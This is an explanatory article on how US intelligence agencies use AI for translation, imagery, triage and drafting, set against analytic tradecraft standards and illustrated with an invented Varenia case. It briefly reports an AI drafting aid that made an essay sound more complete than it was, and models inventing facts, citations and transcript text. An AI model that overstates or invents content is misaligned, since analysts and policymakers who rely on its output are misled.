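# AI Assistants and Human Analysts in Intelligence Work

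## What do intelligence analysts do, and how did machines enter the work?

Intelligence analysts turn information that a government collects, much of it in secret, into assessments that help officials decide what to do. Other people usually do the collecting, for example by recruiting spies or intercepting calls. Analysts read the material, judge how far to trust it, and write down what it probably means. In the past few years, intelligence agencies have handed some of the sorting, translating, summarising and drafting to software built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The agencies say that people still make the final judgement. Most public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes its rules for analysts and has released many older internal papers, so the American system is the main example here.

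### The path of a report

An invented case shows the stages. A clerk in the naval dockyard of Varenia, a coastal state, secretly works for the CIA. In May he tells his case officer, the CIA employee who recruited him and meets with him, that the navy has cancelled all leave for June and taken sea mines out of storage.

This is collection, and it already depends on someone's judgment of what matters. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former case officer, points out that headquarters sends officers requests on specialised subjects, and that an officer who comes across something valuable outside those requests may not recognise its value and so will not report it. Everyone knows that mines matter, but an officer might not report a remark about an obscure component.

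Processing turns the raw material into something an analyst can use. A translator puts the clerk's words into English, another officer removes details that would identify him and adds a note on his access and past reliability, and the report goes to the people who cover Varenia. Satellite images and intercepted calls about the same dockyard pass through similar steps. Far more material arrives than anyone can read, so agencies triage it, which means ranking or filtering it to decide what a person will look at.

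In the analysis stage, the analyst for Varenia compares the clerk's report with the images and the record of earlier naval exercises. She asks whether a clerk could know this, whether he gains by exaggerating, and whether the navy might want foreigners to see the mines. She drafts an assessment, colleagues and a manager review it, and it reaches the policymaker as a paragraph in a morning briefing or as a longer paper. The policymaker's questions go back to the collectors, and the process starts again.

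The same report can start an investigation. An investigator pursues a particular case, such as a suspected spy or a crime. Suppose the clerk adds that Varenia is paying somebody inside the American embassy. The analyst wants to know what Varenia has learned from that person and how it affects the government's plans. The investigator wants to identify the person, and has to decide whose travel records to pull, whom to interview and whether to seek a warrant. An analyst can responsibly write that something is "probably" true, but an investigator who acts on that judgment may put the wrong person under surveillance.

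### The tradecraft standards

American analysts write to a common set of rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, first established the standards in 2007, revised them in January 2015 and approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive itself, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with later amendments, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. In shortened form, an analyst should:

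1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty of major judgements;
3. separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. address what matters to the reader, including implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
7. explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier work;
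8. make accurate judgements, and not dodge hard ones for fear of being wrong;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The rules for expressing uncertainty are the most exact. Analysts who state a likelihood must use a term from one of two parallel sets, and each term corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
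| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strongly the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. Someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that heads has an even chance. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

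These rules come together in a key judgement, a main conclusion of an assessment stated with its likelihood and the analyst's confidence. For Varenia it might run:

> Varenia's navy will probably close the Saren Strait to foreign shipping before 30 June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests on one source with direct access and on satellite images of mines on two piers. In April we judged a closure unlikely, but we changed our view after the navy moved the mines. We assume that the navy did not stage that movement for foreign observers. The main alternative is a routine exercise, which would become more likely if the mines were returned to storage by 10 June.

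An analyst who writes "probably" commits to a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent. The other sentences let a reader find the weak points in the judgement. If the clerk turns out to be a fraud, the policymaker knows how much of the judgement depended on him.

Agencies must evaluate their products against the standards and train analysts in them every year. ODNI reviews products across the agencies and reports its findings to Congress, and an independent ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, normally after they have tried their own agency's procedures. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes the directive for listing relevance to decision-makers only fifth of nine standards, on page six of eight, which may lead some analysts to consider it secondary. But the directive does not rank the standards, and a relevant assessment with a badly described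 source could do more harm than a dull one.

ODNI does not apply the directive to purely law-enforcement information, so much of an investigator's work falls outside it. The directive also contains no rule on AI. Analysts must describe the methods behind a judgement, but the directive leaves open whether a machine's summary counts as a method when an analyst reads it instead of forty original reports.

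### Machines in analysis, 1960 to 2017

People have wanted to give machines part of this work for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. Becker set out the possibilities in *The Computer*, published in the winter of 1960 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal. The agency's central library was receiving about 1,500 documents a day. Becker wanted typists in the field to produce a punched paper tape as they typed each report, so that nobody in Washington would have to retype it for the computer.

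Several of the uses he described are recognisable today. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was experimenting with analyst "profiles", lists of words and phrases that a machine compared with incoming reports to flag matches for the analyst. The CIA was building a system called WALNUT to search millions of biographical records for name checks. Other programs made abstracts by counting the words in a text, setting aside the common ones, scoring the rest for significance and printing the four or five highest-ranked sentences. These abstracts could leave out something vital, but they could not contain invented sentences because every sentence came from the original.

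Becker expected machines to extend human skill and insisted that they did not think. In SAGE, the American air-defence system of the time, computers did most of the routine processing while people made the more important decisions about threats. The promise that a person keeps the final judgement therefore dates back to at least 1960, as does the worry it addresses. Becker wrote that people feared the machine "taking over", and he reassured them that computers in business had not reduced staff numbers.

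A serving CIA analyst returned to Becker's article in June 2026. For *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026) had a current AI model replace "computer" with "AI" in the article while changing as little else as possible. The passages on training, disruption and the routing of reports still read plausibly, but those on hardware became absurd. Becker's caution that smooth machine translation might be many years away now looked too slow as a forecast, and his statement that the machine does not think had become a matter of current debate. Malphurs concludes that the hardest questions concern the institution more than the machine. His exercise is suggestive but weak as a test, because a rewrite that changes so little is bound to preserve much of the argument. He also acknowledges that AI helped draft his own article, and complains that it made things sound more complete than they were.

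Other CIA writers of Becker's era speculated more freely. McCracken, in *Computers in Economic Intelligence*, pictured an analyst of the Soviet economy in 1973 going through his mail at a screen that listed each item's length and priority. Clotworthy, in *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, wondered whether coffee crops and bullfight attendance might help predict the next president of Guatemala. McCracken's console became ordinary office equipment long ago, but the kind of political forecast Clotworthy had in mind is much harder to automate.

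By 1964 artificial intelligence was itself a subject for analysts. The Black Vault's *CIA Scientific Intelligence Reports on Artificial Intelligence Research in the USSR* dates a CIA report on Soviet research to September of that year. Relying chiefly on open Soviet publications, the CIA judged Soviet work about as advanced as American work and likely to progress at least as fast. It thought Moscow wanted decision-making machines to run a complex planned economy, and it distinguished decisions based on incomplete data from decisions based on complete but overwhelming data. Intelligence analysts work with data that is both incomplete and overwhelming. The report also describes a 1962 Moscow conference at which about 1,000 specialists debated whether a machine could think. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov argued that a machine could be smarter than one person, or even a group, but not smarter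 than human society as a whole.

None of this changed how American analysts worked, as they were only monitoring a rival's AI. The report does show why later standards defined terms of probability. It called significant Soviet theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable". The present directive defines that phrase as 80 to 95 per cent, but a reader in 1964 had to guess what it meant.

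Project Maven put machine learning into the processing stage of live operations. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones in the campaign against Islamic State were producing more video than people could watch. He ordered a small team to label footage, obtain algorithms and computing power, and add the algorithms to existing systems in 90-day sprints. The algorithms were to detect objects in the video, classify them and raise alerts.

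Becker's method, in 1960, relied on a programmer to write out every step in advance. Maven's engineers instead trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, on images in which people had already marked the objects. Training adjusted the numbers until the program's answers matched the labels. The early work covered 38 classes of object. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

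The first product, for video from ScanEagle drones, went to the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the deployment area looked different, and they had to refine the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Over those days, the share of objects it identified correctly rose from about 60 per cent to around 80. This was a fast improvement, but the single figure does not separate objects the software missed from those it mislabelled, a difference that matters to an analyst looking for a truck full of explosives. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military intelligence users, but Cukor's doubling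 or tripling of output was a goal, not a measurement.

Becker had also foreseen the use of machines in photo interpretation, mainly because satellites would produce many more pictures and computers could do the geometric calculations. Maven added a machine that proposed what the picture contained.

### Language models and the debate of 2023 and 2024

Maven's software could label a truck but could not write a paragraph about why the truck was there. Large language models can write that paragraph, and much of the argument about them stems from how they write it.

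A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. (The unit is really a token, which may be only part of a word.) During training the program repeatedly predicts the next word of real text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

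P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a word and the bar means "given". The program writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them.

That calculation does not check whether a sentence is true. A model asked how many minelayers Varenia has can produce a sentence such as "the navy operates six minelayers" whether or not its training text held the right number. It has seen countless sentences of that form, but the fact itself may have appeared once or never, so a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. People in the field call such errors hallucinations. In a well-known early case, a lawyer used a model to prepare a brief and received judicial precedents that did not exist. Supplying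 the relevant documents with the question helps, though a model can still misstate them. A model also writes "probably" because the word fits the passage, so the word alone is not evidence that anyone has weighed the sources and arrived at a probability of 55 to 80 per cent.

An AI assistant is software built on such a model that searches, summarises, translates or drafts at a person's request. An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a request for each one. (Case officers use the word "agent" differently, to mean a human source.) The analyst for Varenia might ask an assistant to summarise forty dockyard reports, read the result and decide what to ask next. She might instead tell an agent to find out whether the navy is preparing to close the strait. The agent would then run searches, open files and choose which leads to follow before she saw anything. Assistants and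 agents can use the same model, but they differ in the surrounding software, what it has permission to do, and how many choices it makes before a person checks its work.

When chatbots reached the public, some enthusiasts in and around American intelligence announced a new era, and a few predicted that machines would replace human analysts entirely. Sceptics replied that the important questions are about what a few foreign leaders intend, and that the evidence is partial, contradictory and sometimes planted by opponents. Having more text does not solve these problems. Both camps could agree to let machines write routine updates and summaries, provided that people checked them.

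The agreement rests on a doubtful assumption that handling information and judging it are separate jobs. Anyone who summarises forty reports has to judge what to leave out. Malphurs found AI strongest at preparatory and comparative work and weakest at deciding what matters and what to omit, though he was describing the drafting of one essay. If the same is true of intelligence reporting, AI is weak at part of the task that both camps were ready to hand over.

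Generative AI also let analysts introduce a machine themselves. The computers Becker described needed programmers and operators, so managers controlled their introduction. An analyst can try a chatbot in ordinary language, and, as Malphurs observes, agencies often have to govern a tool that is already in use. He adds that a tool can spread without being integrated, and that security rules, disordered data and the cost of computing still slow official systems.

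Adversaries and frauds have the same tools. Mulligan warns that a source who has lost his access but wants to keep his pay could give a model names, organisational charts and his own past reports, and get back plausible new reports. He presents this as a danger, not a documented case. If the Varenian clerk did this, the analyst would receive a false report that reads like his true ones. She would have to rely on the older checks: whether he could have known what he reported, whether his earlier reports proved accurate, and whether the mines are visible on the piers.

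## Which tasks have agencies given to AI?

American agencies say AI systems already translate foreign material, pick out objects in satellite images and sort incoming reports. They say less about drafting, and much of what they do say is about future use. Current and future uses are easy to confuse, because officials often describe in one speech what officers use today, what a team has tried and what the agency hopes to have in ten years.

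The table uses the same tense as their statements. The NGA is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, and the NRO is the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites.

| Task | In use | Trial, study or early use | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and transcription | CIA | more CIA projects in 2025 | – |
| Finding objects in images | NGA | NRO, on board satellites | – |
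| Triage | CIA, NGA | NSA, with newer models | CIA, in every analytic platform |
| Trend-spotting | NGA, in imagery | NSA | CIA |
| Drafting | NGA, imagery products | CIA, one report | CIA, including key judgements |
| Checking drafts against tradecraft standards | – | – | CIA |

Nearly all of this information comes from the agencies' own statements. Officials made most of them at conferences full of companies that sell software to the agencies, where officials have reason to sound ambitious.

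### Translation and open sources

By October 2024 the CIA was using AI to translate, transcribe and triage material, as Ewbank (2024) wrote in a paper for the Aspen Institute, an American think tank. One of her examples was a platform called Osiris. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit group concerned with technology and national security, also mentions Osiris in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of its own conference. Analysts use tools like Osiris to sort open-source material, meaning information that anyone can obtain or buy, and to notice what public disclosures leave out.

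The CIA was still trying new translation tools in 2025. Politico reported that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, speaking at the SCSP conference on 9 April 2026, named translation and the processing of large datasets among 300 AI projects the agency had tested the year before. (Politico's article also appears as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026).) According to other accounts, the agency ran "more than 300" projects. These counts can include short experiments that were not continued.

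Open-source research is a target for spies. In November 2026 news outlets reported that intruders had broken into an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts used to examine open-source material. The material was public, but IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) cited security specialists' warnings that analysts' searches could show which governments and military developments interested Washington, and where it had blind spots. Nextgov, a trade publication, linked the intrusion to ARTEX, a hacking program built on a language model, though the attackers' identity and exact method remain unclear. AI assistants could make this kind of breach worse, since a question typed in full sentences reveals more than a keyword.

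### Imagery

Agencies have gone furthest in using AI to analyse imagery. The NGA now runs the part of Project Maven that analyses images and video. Its director told a House committee that analysts use computer vision such as Maven's to detect objects automatically, so they can triage images quickly. The director also said that the data reaching the agency will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*).

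The software now marks more objects than people can check. In May 2025 the NGA was using AI to help sift the millions of detections it received every day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). So after one program labels a shape on a pier as a mine, a second program may determine whether anyone looks at it.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists faster searches, more images covered and accuracy at or above the human level among the benefits of Maven. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director in 2025, gave the example of a military targeting cell that cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). That was one cell in one exercise, and the time saved does not show how many of the targets were the right ones. A year later, the deputy director still described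 part of the effort as something the agency was "looking to" do. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that models automate large portions of imagery analysis but interpret context less well than people.

The NGA has also let machines produce and send out whole products. In June 2025 Whitworth said that no human hands had touched these products and that they now carry a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He thought the NGA was the first American intelligence agency to use such a label routinely, and he said it was important that commanders, the defense secretary and the president know what they are looking at. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a matrix, also filled in by software, showing which steps the machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or distributing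 the result. A spokesperson declined to release a picture of the label or its full text.

For Varenia, such a product might be a satellite picture of the dockyard with boxes around eleven objects on two piers, each marked as a probable mine. A reader who knows that a machine found the objects and sent the picture can ask for an analyst's opinion before moving a fleet. But Whitworth also said that people were needed to double-check the AI's final output, which is hard to reconcile with a product that no human hands have touched. Perhaps people check the products afterwards, or check only some of them.

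In May 2026 Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said the agency was finalising a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

The NRO, which supplies many of the pictures, has added more than 200 satellites in recent years and expects the fleet to outgrow what human operators can manage. NRO (2026) describes three uses of AI. The agency says it is now applying AI to the first, recognition on board the satellite, so that a spacecraft can react to what it detects without waiting for the ground. For the other two, it says only that AI "can" let people task satellites in conversational language and "can" make stored data easier to find. The director, Chris Scolese, promised testing, continuous monitoring and a way to see how a model reached its output.

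Scolese's deputy, William Adkins, was blunter about the reason, telling a conference that the office does not have enough people to go through its data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. He said the office already uses AI to test spacecraft and calibrate equipment, but described getting through the imagery as a problem it still had to solve.

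### Triage and trend-spotting

The NSA was matching reports against lists of words and phrases in 1960, when Becker described its experiments, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, says it has used AI for decades. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* quotes David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, as saying in September 2026 that the NSA was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". Given the agency's history, he was presumably thinking of newer models. He expected analysts to use AI in the near future to compare scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks the work can take now, but he did not describe a tool they already had.

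A word list and a language model would flag different calls. Suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which a Varenian officer tells his wife to cancel their June holiday. A list of words about mines, ports and ships would miss the call, but a model asked to look for signs of unusual naval activity might flag it because of the cancelled holiday. The model might also flag many calls about holidays cancelled for unrelated reasons.

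On 27 August, two weeks before Imbordino spoke, Kosiba said that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" on the market and was talking to the leading developers. He would not name the companies or models that the agency already uses (Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*). Analysts would not necessarily use every model the NSA can access. The agency has a leading part in a voluntary government programme for testing new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and it may want some of them only to find out how well they can hack. It could also lose access to models it already uses. In June, export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models threatened to disrupt some of the NSA's work with one of them (Defense One, 2026).

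Kosiba promised that use of the models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check" compliance with the law. That matters a great deal at an agency that intercepts communications, but an officer who confirms that the NSA was entitled to collect forty calls has not confirmed that the machine summarised them correctly. On analysis itself, Kosiba said only that AI should help analysts and not replace them, because a model could not replace their creative thinking.

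Other parts of the government have the same backlog with written text. Barnett Koven, who runs AI and data work at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, says in ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two* that the State Department exchanges about 3,000 cables a day with its posts abroad, far more than anyone can read. He once worked on software that extracted and categorised the cables' contents so that officials could search them. It took half a dozen people six months, using methods older than generative AI. He estimates that two people could do it in weeks with current tools. Koven's employer sponsored the podcast and sells this kind of work, so the estimate is partly promotional, but it suggests why agencies that already had filters are looking at new ones.

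The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the armed forces, has said more about its goals for AI than about its current use. Its director, Lieutenant General James Adams, wants data organised so that machines can take over many rote tasks and free analysts for analysis. At least one of the agency's tools has reached the field. A general from US Indo-Pacific Command told the SCSP conference that his staff could deploy tools like ChatDIA in as little as three months.

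### Drafting and the "AI coworker"

Ellis set out the CIA's most detailed public plan for AI in a speech in April 2026. He said that within a couple of years all the agency's analytic platforms would have "AI coworkers", described as a kind of classified generative AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that they would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. They would also triage material and flag trends for analysts to review. Politico's account adds that they would help test conclusions.

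Ellis said, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," but this is hard to reconcile with the first job on his list. If an AI coworker proposes that Varenia's navy "will probably close the Saren Strait", it has chosen a conclusion and a likelihood, and the analyst starts by deciding whether to disagree. Ellis may have meant a narrower job, such as tidying the wording of a judgement the analyst has already reached. The published reports of the speech don't make clear which he meant.

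Comparing drafts with the standards is a more modest job, at least in part. Software can easily catch a sentence that combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which ODNI forbids, or an expression of probability that is not on the approved list. Other standards are much harder to check from the draft alone. The coworker would need the dockyard clerk's file to tell whether an analyst has described his reliability properly, and it would have to identify the plausible alternatives itself to tell whether she has weighed them. Ellis did not say in any published account which of the nine standards the tool would cover.

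MeriTalk reported that Ellis said on 8 September that the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models, and that he expected more uses to emerge as the agency combined the models with real-world data. In that account he named neither the models nor their tasks, so some of the promised coworkers may have arrived early, or officers may be using something simpler.

Ellis said in April that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and that officers would manage teams of AI agents to increase the speed and scale of their work. He said that people would still make the key decisions, but he did not say what counts as a key decision.

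### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Ellis also announced that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts vary considerably on how much of the work the AI did. Defense One and its sister publication Government Executive, in *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), reported only that the agency had used AI to generate the report. SCSP, which hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted", while Politico called it "autonomous". The technology site The Decoder relayed Politico's story in *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* and called the report "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor published *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

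All of these outlets paraphrase Ellis on this point, though several quote him on others. The claim seems to have become stronger as outlets repeated it, and the safest version is simply that AI generated a report. SCSP's term "AI-assisted" deserves some weight because SCSP ran the event, but it comes from a short promotional summary whose writer may not have chosen the word carefully.

An "autonomous" system might do all or only some of the work of choosing the subject, searching the files, selecting the evidence, writing the text, checking it and sending it out. A system that did the searching and writing, then handed the text to an analyst for approval, could be called autonomous in one sense, but it would not justify Semafor's statement that no human was involved. A matrix like the NGA's, which records the machine's part in each step, would show which arrangement was used.

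"Report" is ambiguous too. At the CIA it can mean an analyst's assessment, with key judgements, or information from a single source, written up for analysts to use. LegalTech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a commentator's enthusiastic write-up of the speech, describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. If that is right, the machine may have written up raw intelligence without assessing what it meant. But no other account mentions the directorate, and this one contains errors elsewhere. It describes a doubling of the CIA's technology reporting as a 200 per cent increase, and says AI agents already do triage that Defense One says they will do in the future.

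The report's date is uncertain, since Defense One's wording suggests 2025 and other accounts say only "recently". The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, which model produced it, who reviewed or received it, or whether it was any good. It may have been a routine item that a customer relied on, or a demonstration that never left the agency. It was also a first only for the CIA, as the NGA was circulating machine-generated products at the highest levels of government by June 2025.

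### Speed and risk

John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, told an Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June 2026 that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said it could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. In the CIA's text of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he also compares the capabilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons".

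Ratcliffe did not say which risks he considered smart. A clumsy search tool wastes time but is easy to withdraw, whereas an invented detail in an assessment may reach a policymaker, who may act on it before anyone corrects it. Ratcliffe repeated the usual assurance that "only people can decide which path to follow", but choosing a path is at least as much the policymaker's job as the analyst's, and he did not say how much of the work before that choice machines would do.

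Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, he said, and had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. He credited a new acquisition framework, less red tape and the delegation of authority to the lowest possible level. He did not say how many of the purchases were AI, or whether the six-month target includes the security assessment.

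Both agencies are also reorganising. The CIA has turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and computing. It has also begun what Ratcliffe called a "data sprint" to standardise its records and train officers to use them. The sprint may matter more to analysts than any new model, because an assistant cannot search files it cannot reach or read. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the NSA planned five new mission centres, including one for AI, and expected to start in October 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), the new structure should be fully working in January 2027.

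### Britain, and the investigators

Much less information is public about other countries. Semafor reported that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024, but did not name a task. Sir Richard Moore, a former head of MI6, told the SCSP conference that AI greatly shortens the time between picking up information on a battlefield and acting on it. His remark describes what the technology can do but does not establish whether MI6 officers use it to translate intercepted messages, rank reports or write them.

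Investigators' tools are harder to document than analysts' tools, partly because describing one can help a suspect avoid it. Koven discusses the use of AI to enforce export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these controls. The Chinese military can hide its purchases from the bureau behind a network of shell companies. One technique is entity resolution, in which software compares details such as names, addresses and directors to work out which records belong to the same company. Another is predictive modelling, which uses past cases to estimate which new ones deserve attention.

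This contractor's account is about regulatory enforcement, which is quite different from hunting for a spy in an embassy. But the same technique would suit a spy hunt, because the investigator also has to decide whether the "J. Maren" on a hotel bill is the "Jon Marren" on a visa form. Wrongly joining two records may put an error in a paragraph of an analyst's report, but in an investigation it may make an unrelated person a suspect.

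## How does an AI assistant work through a mass of reporting?

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text with each question. Before it can answer a question about a million messages, other programs have to turn recordings and foreign documents into English, index the result and choose the few passages the model will read. The agencies have said little about the design of their assistants, but public research systems mostly follow these steps in roughly the same order. Each step passes on text or numbers, usually without marking which parts are uncertain.

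Suppose the analyst for Varenia has a million messages in her system, some of them recorded phone calls, and types, "Is the navy preparing to close the Saren Strait?"

### From recordings to English text

Transcription turns audio into text. Mark Segal, as head of the NSA's research directorate, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* that this lets an analyst type a few keywords instead of listening to thousands of hours of audio.

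In a typical modern speech recogniser, one part converts the sound into numbers and a language model writes words that fit those numbers. If the sound is faint or absent, the language model tends to write something anyway. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that is still very widely used. One version wrote words for 61.9 per cent of 42 clips of empty-room noise and for 97 per cent of 600 clips of music. The invented text tends to come from a small set of phrases, such as "thank you for watching". It is much rarer when the recording contains speech. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of transcriptions. According to *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), several recent recognisers still wrote text for more than a quarter of files that contained only noise.

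Training a speech recogniser to output nothing during silence can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli also tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose makers had added recordings without speech to its training. It wrote words for only 16.7 per cent of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1 per cent of short spoken phrases, against 69.8 per cent for ordinary Whisper. On a tapped line with long pauses, ordinary Whisper may add words an officer never said, while the Malaysian version may omit his one-word answer. Zolkepli then trained a version on silence and on spoken examples of the stock phrases, and it did better on both counts, so an agency need not accept one fault to reduce the other, though it does have to test for both.

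When software transcribes ordinary speech, its usual mistake is a wrong word, and the error rate depends heavily on the speaker. The same version of Whisper had an error rate of 3.5 per cent on clearly read English and 31.8 per cent on real Malaysian speech, in which people often switch languages mid-sentence.

Current models translate ordinary foreign prose into English well, and their worst failures seem to come with rare terms. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade three commercial models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The models did well on a work of general argument. In a book of drug recipes, they badly mistranslated two passages with many rare terms but translated the rest nearly as well as the general prose. The correlation between the rarity of the terms and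 the quality of the translation was −0.97, though two very bad passages in a small sample probably account for much of that.

Naval slang is very different from Ancient Greek, but the same check should work for both. Software can measure how rare the terms in each message are and send the messages with the rarest terms to a human translator. Without such a check, a model might translate a Varenian sailor's word for a sea mine as "barrel". The English sentence would read naturally, and a later search for mines might not find it.

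### Names and links

Extraction lists the people, places, ships and organisations in the English text, and the links between them. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which came out of workshops with American and Australian practitioners, suggests that software could then examine this network to identify key persons of influence.

Suppose a Varenian officer says on the phone, "Orlo's brother thinks Orlo may get the minelayers." A careful record would keep this as the brother's opinion, but a simple one would read "Orlo – commands – minelayers", leaving out the brother and his doubt. Under the tradecraft standards, analysts should keep information separate from judgement, but here the software has merged the two before the analyst sees anything.

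The software may also merge two men called Orlo into one, or treat one man as two because his name is spelled two ways. Even a correct network can mislead. The person with the most links may be the most powerful officer in the navy, or he may just be the one whose phone the agency taps.

### Search by similarity

Software next cuts long documents into passages. The organisers of the TREC 2024 RAG Track, part of a yearly public evaluation of search systems, split about 11 million web documents into 113.5 million passages, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). Each passage was ten sentences long and started five sentences after the one before. The overlap keeps most neighbouring sentences together, but if a report opens with a warning that its source has exaggerated before, that warning can still end up in a different passage from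 the claim it qualifies.

An embedding model, another kind of neural network, takes in each passage and puts out a vector, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them. Developers train the model so that passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The analyst's question gets a vector too, and the search returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity to it:

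cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector and i runs through the positions in the list. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With vectors of only three numbers, the question might be (2, 1, 0) and a report on mines (3, 1, 1). The products then add up to 7 and the lengths are √5 and √11, so the score is 7 ÷ 7.42, or 0.94. A report on dockyard wages with the vector (0, 1, 3) scores 1 ÷ 7.07, or 0.14, so the search ranks the report on mines first.

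The score measures resemblance, which is often a poor guide to what the analyst needs. "The navy will close the strait" and "the navy will not close the strait" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors may lie close together. A report on a closure six years ago may score as high as one from last week. According to the survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), compressing text of any length into a fixed-size vector also loses exact wording. This is a problem for an analyst searching for a particular ship's hull number.

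Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of the vectors also sets a mathematical limit on which sets of documents a search can return together. With two numbers per vector, the directions of five documents lie around a circle, and the two closest to any question are always neighbours. Five documents make ten possible pairs but only five pairs of neighbours, so no question can retrieve the other five pairs. Longer vectors permit many more combinations, but never all once the collection is large enough. Weller and colleagues found that leading models failed on a test built from very simple questions.

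Designers therefore combine several kinds of search. In the ranking step, a slower model processes the question together with each passage on a shortlist, then reorders the list. This can correct many of the errors above because the model compares the actual words, but it can't add a passage that the search left off the shortlist.

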